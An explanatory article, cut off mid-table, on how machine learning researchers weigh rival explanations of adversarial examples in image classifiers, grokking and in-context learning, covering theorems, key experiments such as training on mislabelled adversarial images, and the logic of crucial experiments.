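# How machine learning research decides between rival explanations of the same phenomenon

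## Three phenomena and the explanations offered for them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows, so researchers often notice that networks do something odd long before they know why. Several explanations can then circulate for years, each supported by experiments.

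Researchers disagree about why a tiny change to a picture can fool an image classifier (adversarial examples), why some networks fit their training data but only much later learn to handle new cases (grokking), and how language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt (in-context learning). The dispute over adversarial examples is the oldest. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues wrote in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that the field had reached no consensus on an explanation, and Gorton and Lewis wrote the same in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

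### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so little that a person would not relabel it, yet misclassified by the model. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly. The changes were so slight that a person could hardly see them, but AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) used a picture that their network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network then classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

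The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a budget in this norm limits the overall change. The budget for the panda image was 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within a budget. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attacker repeats one update:

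xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ]

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by a step α in that direction, and if the result exceeds the budget, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest permitted image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step of this kind to make the image that the network misclassified as a gibbon.

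An adversarial example transfers when it was made for one model but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues distorted images of handwritten digits until one small network misread all of them, then gave the same images to a network of a different size, which misread 20.3%. Stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. An explanation therefore has to cover both why adversarial examples exist and why separately trained networks share them. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured the examples as rare "pockets" in the input space, hard to hit by random sampling. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such extreme irregularity would give different networks no reason to fail on the same images.

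"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that linearity makes networks vulnerable. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

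Gilmer and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to the high dimension of the input space. In a space with very many dimensions, a small region of errors can lie close to almost every point, so any classifier that makes a few mistakes on ordinary data will have a mistake near most inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, they estimate that this set has about 3,060 dimensions, while the set of natural images of a class has around 20. On this view, every image is near every class because each class fills nearly the whole space.

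The non-robust features account puts the source in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average does not fall below zero after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each input:

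- useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
- robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ ≥ 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a perturbation within the allowed size can reverse that relationship. Ordinary training favors any feature that helps predict the label, so networks rely on non-robust features too, and attackers can flip them. Adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar features.

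Off-manifold accounts start from the data manifold, the low-dimensional region of input space where natural data lie. Training fixes a network's behaviour on the manifold but does little to constrain it in the surrounding space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that there are many directions leading off a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space. The accounts differ on what the decision boundary (the surface where the network's answer changes) does near the manifold. In Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data. Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe training as first moving the boundary very close to the image manifold, then forming shallow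 bulges, or dimples, in the boundary that put each training image on its correct side. A short step straight off the manifold then crosses the boundary.

The last of the five rivals is superposition, a network's representation of more features than it has dimensions, by giving them non-orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noticed a link with adversarial examples and were "hesitant to speculate" how far it held in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, spell the mechanism out. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of unit length and an activation aᵢ, and the network's internal state h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j then gives

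vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The second term is interference, which occurs when activating one feature changes the readout of another whose direction is not orthogonal to it. This term is small on natural data because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly change many features together so that their interference adds up in favour of the wrong class.

### Grokking

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) train a small network on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on 40% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and is tested on the rest. It can reach perfect accuracy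 on the training pairs while doing no better than guessing on the others. If training continues far beyond that point, accuracy on the unseen pairs may climb steeply.

Two terms recur in the explanations. The weight norm is the overall size of the parameters, usually measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, and most early demonstrations of grokking used it or something similar.

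Prieto and colleagues set out the main rival explanations of grokking. Liu and colleagues tied it to the weight norm. They proposed that networks generalise only when the norm is within a narrow range, and that the delay is the time training takes to reach that range. Varma and colleagues proposed circuit efficiency, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. On their account, one circuit memorises the training pairs, while another forms more slowly but computes the answer with less weight, so weight decay gradually favours it.

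A third group of papers describes a shift from lazy learning to feature learning. In the lazy phase, the weights hardly move from their starting values, and the network fits the data using the features it began with. It builds features suited to the task only later.

Prieto and colleagues point to numerical instability. Once a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs without changing any answers, which delays generalisation. If nothing limits this growth, the outputs become so unequal that the computer's arithmetic rounds the smaller terms away. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves exactly 1. The loss is then rounded to zero, and the useful part of the gradient vanishes.

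### In-context learning

A language model given the text "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:" will probably continue with "chien", even though the prompt doesn't tell it to translate into French. In-context learning is this improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers who want tighter control replace the words with numbers. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) follow a template by Garg and colleagues. They train small models on sequences of pairs x, f(x), drawing a new function f for each sequence, and ask for the value of f at a new x.

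The models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads. For each token, an attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and passes information forward from them.

Rød and colleagues review four competing accounts of in-context learning. In the gradient-descent account, processing the prompt amounts to training a small model inside the large one. Von Oswald and colleagues supported this account by constructing an attention layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues treat in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, the model learns during training a range of tasks that could underlie a text, then uses the examples to infer which one applies.

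The remaining two explanations involve specific parts of the network. Olsson and colleagues emphasise induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Todd and colleagues found function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt, such as "translate into French", to the place where the model produces its answer.

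### Sufficient, necessary and contributing causes

The claim that X causes adversarial examples can mean different things. A sufficient cause can produce the phenomenon alone, a necessary cause is one without which it cannot occur, and a contributing cause accounts for part of it. Goodfellow and colleagues shift between two of these meanings. In their introduction they write that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", and the εmn calculation is enough to show that. In their abstract they call linearity the "primary cause" of neural networks' vulnerability. This second claim is about how much of the vulnerability of real networks linearity accounts for, which no calculation on a linear model can establish.

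Showing that one explanation is sufficient does not rule out a rival, since faulty wiring and a dropped cigarette are each sufficient to burn down a house. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that vulnerability may also arise from phenomena other than non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but "not necessary". Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be a major contributing factor or "even the primary cause", a claim that also requires evidence about how much of the vulnerability it causes.

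Claims of necessity are easier to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Prieto and colleagues obtained grokking without weight decay in networks whose weight norm was rising. If that result holds, a falling norm is not necessary for grokking, although weight decay may still be one way to cause it.

Contribution is harder to establish because a cause can contribute in two ways. It might fully explain some cases and play no part in others, or it might be one of several causes acting together in every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes the first view and separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. To find out which way a cause contributes, an experimenter has to measure each cause's share, which a single yes-or-no test can't do.

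### Levels of explanation

Some of the accounts do not compete, because they answer different questions. The non-robust features account is about data, specifically brittle patterns that are in the images before anyone trains a network. Superposition is about how a trained network represents what it has learned. The dimpled manifold account is mostly about how the boundary reaches its final position during training. A person could believe all three, and Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to the older explanations.

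This division of labour still leaves some conflict between the two accounts. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness in terms of the data and the budget, without reference to a network. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in a network where it has its own direction and brittle in one where it shares a direction with other features. So if a network is given more room to represent features while the data stay fixed, the superposition account predicts that it will be less vulnerable even if it keeps using the same features, whereas the features account gives no reason to expect this.

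The explanations of in-context learning differ in another way. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference describe the computation, while induction heads and function-vector heads are candidates for the parts of the model that perform it. Evidence for function-vector heads therefore does not establish whether the model is doing something Bayesian. The two computational accounts can also predict the same answer. In fitting a straight line to noisy points under the usual Gaussian assumptions, Bayesian inference gives the same answer as standard regularised regression, and gradient descent can reach it too, so a model that gives this answer supports both accounts.

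Of the four explanations of grokking, circuit efficiency gives the most detail about what the network ends up representing, while the other three mainly concern how training proceeds. The sharpest conflict is between the weight-norm and numerical-instability explanations, which differ on whether the norm has to decrease.

### Crucial experiments and the trouble with them

A crucial experiment is one for which two explanations predict different results, so either result counts against one of them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. In his 1964 *Science* article "Strong Inference", the biophysicist John Platt advised scientists to write down several alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. He thought molecular biology had moved so fast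 because its practitioners did this habitually.

Strong inference needs hypotheses that exclude one another. When explanations give only sufficient causes, or apply at different levels, researchers must first make them specific enough to predict different observations. The table gives one such prediction for each explanation. The predictions are based on deliberately strong versions of the explanations, and a defender might accept only a weaker version.

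| Explanation | A prediction that sets it apart | Rival that gives no reason to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial examples** | | |
| Linearity | Networks that respond less linearly to their inputs are harder to fool | Non-robust features |
| High dimension | On the same data, models with the same test error have errors equally close by, whatever their design | Linearity |
| Non-robust features | A network trained only on adversarial images, labelled with the wrong class they imitate, classifies ordinary images well | Off-manifold boundaries |
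| Off-manifold boundaries | An attack confined to the data manifold fails, or needs a far larger change | High dimension |
| Superposition | Vulnerability falls when the network has a separate dimension for each feature, with the data unchanged | Non-robust features |
| **Grokking** | | |
| Weight norm | Test accuracy rises only when the norm enters a particular range | Numerical instability |
| Circuit efficiency | A network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on far fewer examples | Lazy to feature learning |
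| Lazy to feature learning | Starting the network outside the lazy phase removes the delay, even without weight decay | Circuit efficiency |
| Numerical instability | More precise arithmetic lets generalisation go further without weight decay | Weight norm |
| **In-context learning** | | |
| Gradient descent | The model's answers, errors included, match those of a learner stopped after a few gradient steps | Bayesian inference |
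| Bayesian inference | Tasks that were rare in training need more examples in the prompt | Gradient descent |
| Induction heads | Removing these heads destroys in-context learning even where function-vector heads remain | Function vectors |
| Function vectors | Inserting the heads' output into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task | Induction heads |

A failed prediction still may not refute an explanation, because a defender can always blame an auxiliary assumption used to derive the prediction. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine objection. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. His example was Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which many took as a refutation of the theory that light consists of particles. Duhem argued that the finding refuted only the combination of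 that theory and other assumptions, such as how the particles would behave in water, and that logic alone could not show which of these was wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in 1951.

Machine learning experiments rely on many auxiliary assumptions. When an attack finds no adversarial example, perhaps none exists, or perhaps the attack was weak. Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, using data on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and they found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. A defender of the idea can reasonably blame the assumption that spheres can stand in for photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is itself 499-dimensional, so only one direction leads off it at any point, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument depends on there being many.

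Such a defence is useful when it yields a prediction of its own. In grokking experiments, small networks without weight decay often never generalised. The natural inference that they needed weight decay assumed that the arithmetic was accurate enough not to affect the result. Prieto and colleagues tested this auxiliary assumption by using 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic for the step that turns the network's outputs into probabilities. When the training set was large enough for generalisation to begin, the rounding errors set in later and test accuracy rose further before it stalled.

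## What simple models and theorems show about adversarial examples

Deep networks are hard to analyse exactly, so researchers first argued about adversarial examples using simpler cases where they could prove what must happen, such as linear classifiers, toy images and points on a sphere. They have mostly disagreed about whether the proofs also apply to deep networks and photographs.

### Rare pockets

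Szegedy and colleagues suggested, only as a possible explanation, that the pockets are rare but "dense", like the fractions among the real numbers, so that one lies very close to almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin describe a classifier that behaves this way. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every fraction wrong. A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier makes no errors in testing. But every number has misclassified fractions arbitrarily close to it.

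The example shows that a classifier can have perfect test results and still make errors everywhere. Tanay and Griffin point out that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause. But they had also found adversarial examples for softmax regression, a linear method whose flat boundaries between classes leave no room for pockets.

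### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of its n pixel values, written w·x. A perturbation η adds w·η to that sum. If every pixel changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the terms of w·η all have the same sign and add up to εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the sum far less, because its terms mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, n terms with random signs typically add up to about εm√n. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the aimed perturbation shifts the sum about 28 times as far as the random one.

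Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that deep networks were close enough to linear for the same method to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss. The result is the fast gradient sign method, which is equivalent to a single PGD step of size ε.

With ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), softmax regression misclassified 99.9% of the altered MNIST test digits. A maxout network, a deep network of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The perturbation is visible, but people can still read the digits.

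Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the maxout network's scores for one digit as the perturbation size ε increased. The scores changed almost linearly, and the network misclassified the digit over long continuous ranges of ε. This is strong evidence against the explanation that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. It is weaker evidence that linearity is the main cause, because a step along the gradient should also fool the network if the decision boundary is close to the image for some other reason.

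The linear explanation offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation can fool a network if it is large enough and points roughly the same way as the network's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, so they fail on the same images and give the same wrong answers. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. When softmax regression and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

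Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but not the only one. But even the supposedly nonlinear model, an RBF network, agreed with the other models much more often than the 11% expected if wrong answers fell evenly on the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network, while the non-robust features account would attribute it to patterns in the data that all three models had learned.

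Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival ideas. The first was that generative training, in which a model learns what digits look like and not just how to label them, would make the model resist adversarial examples. A model trained this way misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarial ones. The second idea was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out if several networks were averaged. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of examples aimed at a single member. This is strong evidence against the second idea. The result for the first is narrower, since they allowed that some other form of generative training might help.

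The linear explanation, unlike its rivals, predicts that less linear models are harder to fool. The RBF network gave this some support. It misread 55.4% of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with quadratic units, every model nonlinear enough to resist attack also had a high error on its own training data. They could not test the prediction fairly because making a network less linear also made it worse at the task.

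### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin objected that the shift εmn has to be compared with the sum w·x that it must overturn. A larger image adds terms to both. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

Tanay and Griffin illustrated this by enlarging the 3s and 7s in MNIST from 28 to 200 pixels a side, interpolating the new pixels and adding a little noise to both versions. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide gap between the classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 perturbation that made each one misread 99% of the test digits was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones.

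The larger perturbation covers 40,000 pixels instead of 784. Dividing each figure by the square root of the number of pixels gives the typical change to one pixel:

- 28 × 28 images: 4.6 / 28 ≈ 0.164
- 200 × 200 images: 31 / 200 = 0.155

The number of dimensions rose 51-fold, and the perturbation was about as visible as before.

How far this objection applies depends on what the extra pixels contain. In an enlarged digit, each new pixel nearly repeats its neighbours, so w·x grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, n, as the attacker's shift does. If the terms of w·x were independent and as often negative as positive, w·x would typically grow only as √n, while the attacker's shift would still grow as n. Every added dimension would then help the attacker, as Goodfellow and colleagues thought. The enlarged digits therefore refute the claim that more dimensions always make a linear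 classifier easier to fool, but leave open what happens when the extra pixels carry new information.

A second objection was that linear behaviour is not enough to produce adversarial examples, even in high dimensions. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel on the right about the same weight. If those weights are 1, the sum is 0 for a black half and 5,000 for a white one, with the boundary at 2,500. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change each of the 5,000 pixels by 0.5. This turns the right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, although it is linear and its input has 10,000 dimensions.

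Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection was that the perturbations look different in linear models and deep networks. Those for linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those for deep networks on photographs are invisible and look like noise. The failures of linear models may therefore be a different phenomenon. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data, still allows the boundary to be flat.

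A later theorem shows what the linear argument was missing. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, compare a linear classifier with the true rule, which they also take to be linear. Let d be an image's distance from the classifier's boundary, D its distance from the true boundary, and θ the angle between the two. If the classifier labels the image correctly, an attacker who steps just past the classifier's boundary has made an adversarial example whenever

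D > d · |cos θ|

The attacker has to move only slightly further than d, so the change is small when d is small. In the task with black and white halves, the classifier had learned almost exactly the true rule. The angle was close to zero and the two distances were nearly equal, so there were no adversarial examples. A linear classifier is vulnerable to them when it has learned a different direction from the true one, or has put its boundary much closer to the data than the true boundary is.

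### Theorems about high-dimensional space

Gilmer and colleagues backed the high-dimension account with a theorem about their two concentric spheres, which had radii of 1 and 1.3. The task was to tell which sphere a point came from. They proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on it to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and equals 2.33 for 99% accuracy.

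The proof depends on concentration of measure, the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Errors are as far as possible from typical points when they all sit in a cap around a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface stops at a latitude of about 79 degrees, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface comes within about 6 degrees of the equator, so even this arrangement leaves almost every point close to an error.

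Real networks came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks in three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Models with the same error rate had errors at about the same distance, as the high-dimension account predicts. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

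High dimension alone was not enough to produce adversarial examples, however. Given unlimited training data, a network with quadratic units separated the spheres perfectly in the same 500 dimensions and had no adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on only a million points, it had adversarial examples, although it still made no mistakes on 20 million random points.

They also checked whether a similar limit could explain vulnerability on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3. Since the geometry of the digits would have allowed errors about five times further away, something other than that geometry must explain why they were so close.

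Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on the error rate. They considered all images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill an n-dimensional cube, and a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. Draw a random image from that class. The classifier either misreads it or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

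1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This form uses the exponent as corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). U is the highest density the class reaches, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly through the cube. In that case, an ε of 1 leaves more than 99% of images vulnerable. For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 units apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison.

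The result depends almost entirely on U. Images from a class spread evenly through the cube would look like television static, and real classes are concentrated in a much smaller part of it. If a class used only half the range of each pixel value, it would fill 1/2ⁿ of the cube, and U would be at least 2ⁿ. With 3,072 pixel values, the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 26, nearly half the distance between opposite corners.

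Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. The dimensions are nearly equal, but the photographs are more varied and less tightly clustered. Networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, even when they had been trained on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the images mattered more than their dimension.

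In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if any classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, then at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks as exp(−nε) or faster. This concentration is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since two classes could be concentrated in the same region. If the regions also stay apart when each expands by 2ε, a robust classifier exists. In one of their examples, a simple linear classifier is robust on a sphere of any dimension because one class is packed tightly around a single point. These results are consistent with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which covers classes that are spread out. Pal and colleagues argue that human vision, which is fairly robust, suggests that natural images are concentrated in this way. Their theorem gives no general way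 to find a robust classifier.

### What happens when image resolution rises

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used real images to test the density assumption and the effect of dimension. The images were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators, for which the task was to name the generator. They shrank each picture to several sizes to change the number of pixels while keeping the subject the same.

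Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured crowding by fitting a box around all the images of a class and writing its volume as exp(−λn). Under Shafahi and colleagues' assumption of a bounded density, λ would have to approach zero as n grows. Instead, it averaged 0.80 for the seed photographs at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96 pixels. With values like these, the formula gives a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. The estimates are rough because the method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers made up to 100 altered copies of each original. A box around copies of a few hundred photographs may be smaller than the class really is. But λ would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the formula to guarantee anything.

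Attacks became easier as resolution rose, but they should have become harder if crowded classes were enough to make networks robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four designs and four training regimes, and searched with PGD for the smallest perturbation that fooled each one. The table gives results for the most robust network at each resolution. In eleven of twelve cases, that network was trained on adversarial examples. The middle columns show the typical change per pixel, calculated from the perturbation's mean squared error, as a share of the full range from black to white.

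| Images | Change needed to fool 90% at 64 pixels a side | Change needed to fool 90% at 400 pixels a side | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.6% | 0.7% | about 15 times |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.8% | about 6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.8% | 0.2% | over 20 times |

For Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the same measure barely changed. The two results are compatible because the experiments used different classifiers and different images. Tanay and Griffin used a linear classifier that learned nearly the same pattern of weights at both sizes. Shafahi and colleagues had also enlarged MNIST, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best possible classifier exactly as vulnerable, once ε is scaled to the larger image. Yet their ordinarily trained deep networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits.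 With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool the networks doubled each time the side of the image doubled, matching the scaling in the theorem. They attributed the extra vulnerability of the ordinarily trained networks to weak training.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives a possible reason for this behaviour. It proves that in many standard network designs, before any training, vulnerability to small perturbations grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions. On this view, the vulnerability comes from how people build and initialise networks, not from the geometry of the data.

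The images differed as well. An enlarged digit contains no more information than the original, whereas a photograph at 400 pixels a side has fine detail that the 64-pixel version lacks. A network can use that detail to classify, and an attacker can alter it. The effect was largest for the AI-generated pictures, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a task relies on weak cues. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data together or from the networks. Training the same networks on 64-pixel photographs enlarged to 400 pixels would be one way to find out, because it adds dimensions without adding detail. Salvatore and colleagues focus instead on the dimension of the set of images a network accepts as one class. Training can reduce this dimension.

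### From a sufficient cause to the actual one

Proving that certain conditions are enough to produce adversarial examples can show that another supposed requirement is unnecessary. The linear argument showed that adversarial examples do not need extreme nonlinearity, and the spheres example showed that they need not lie off the data manifold. Such a proof cannot show that its conditions hold in a real network. The concentration theorems imply that attacks get easier as dimension rises, and attacks on photographs did get easier as dimension rose. But the photographs did not satisfy the theorems' density assumption, so the theorems cannot explain that result, and it lends them little support.

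Counterexamples to sufficiency are also limited, because a cause that isn't sufficient can still contribute. The black and white half-images prove that a linear classifier can be safe from adversarial examples, but linearity may still account for part of the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs. Researchers have to check the conditions inside those networks to find out how much.

Petersen and Zech state one such condition for ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made of many linear pieces joined together. Their linear argument applies to an image if the piece around it extends further than the step needed to cross the network's decision boundary, and if that step does not change the true class. An experimenter could compare the two distances for each image. If the piece extended further than the step, linearity would be enough to explain that adversarial example. A shorter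 piece would be harder to interpret, because neighbouring pieces can slope in nearly the same direction, and the network may then act as if it were linear well beyond a single piece.

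## Training on mislabelled adversarial images to test the features account

Ilyas and colleagues used photographs and full-sized networks to study what makes real networks vulnerable, which the theorems about simple models could not show. They altered the images or labels in a training set, trained a network on the result, and tested it on new, ordinary photographs. In their best-known experiment, every training label looked wrong to a person, yet the network classified ordinary photographs far more accurately than it would have by guessing.

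### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues count any function of an image as a feature, and they call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label until an attacker reverses it. A made-up example shows why a classifier would rely on such features. Two independent measurements separate cats from dogs. Measurement A averages +1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both are normally distributed, the sign of A identifies the animal 84% of the time, and the sign of B almost always does. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, the sign of A is still right 79% of the time, but the sign of B is almost always wrong.

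The most accurate classifier for such data weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance. That gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 250, so the classifier relies mainly on B, which the attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind, with two Gaussian clusters, and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A shift of 0.2 is small by the attacker's measure but equals ten standard deviations of B.

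### Two worlds

In a later reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same six researchers explained what they wanted their experiments to decide and described two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples come from faults in a particular model. The model gives a large weight to some feature that does not help with natural images, and an attacker only has to change that feature slightly. In World 2, the attacker changes patterns that help to classify new images. World 1 would be better news, because reducing a model's faults, such as overfitting, would also make it harder to fool.

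The two worlds lead to different predictions about training a new network on mislabelled adversarial images. To build the training set, researchers make an adversarial example from each original training image and give it the wrong label that the attack aimed for. For example, a cat photograph altered so that the original network classifies it as a deer is labelled as a deer. In World 1, the new network would rely on the accidental feature and fail on ordinary photographs, where that feature has no predictive value. In World 2, it would learn real deer patterns from the perturbations and recognise ordinary deer.

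### Four training sets

Ilyas and colleagues made four altered versions of CIFAR-10, whose small photographs fall into ten classes. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

To build the **robust set**, the researchers first trained a robust network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training. For each training image x, they then picked another training image at random and changed its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's last internal layer produced almost the same output for it as for x. They gave the finished image x's label. Because they had picked the starting image without regard to that label, only the features used by the robust network should predict the label.

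The **non-robust set** came from the same procedure, but with an ordinarily trained network instead of the robust one. These images still look like their starting images, so most of the labels look wrong.

For the **random set**, they chose a random target class for each image and used 100 steps of PGD, changing the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, to make an ordinary network classify it as the target. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. They made the **deterministic set** the same way, except that the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled a deer.

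They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, first without perturbation and then under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

| Training set | Clean test images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
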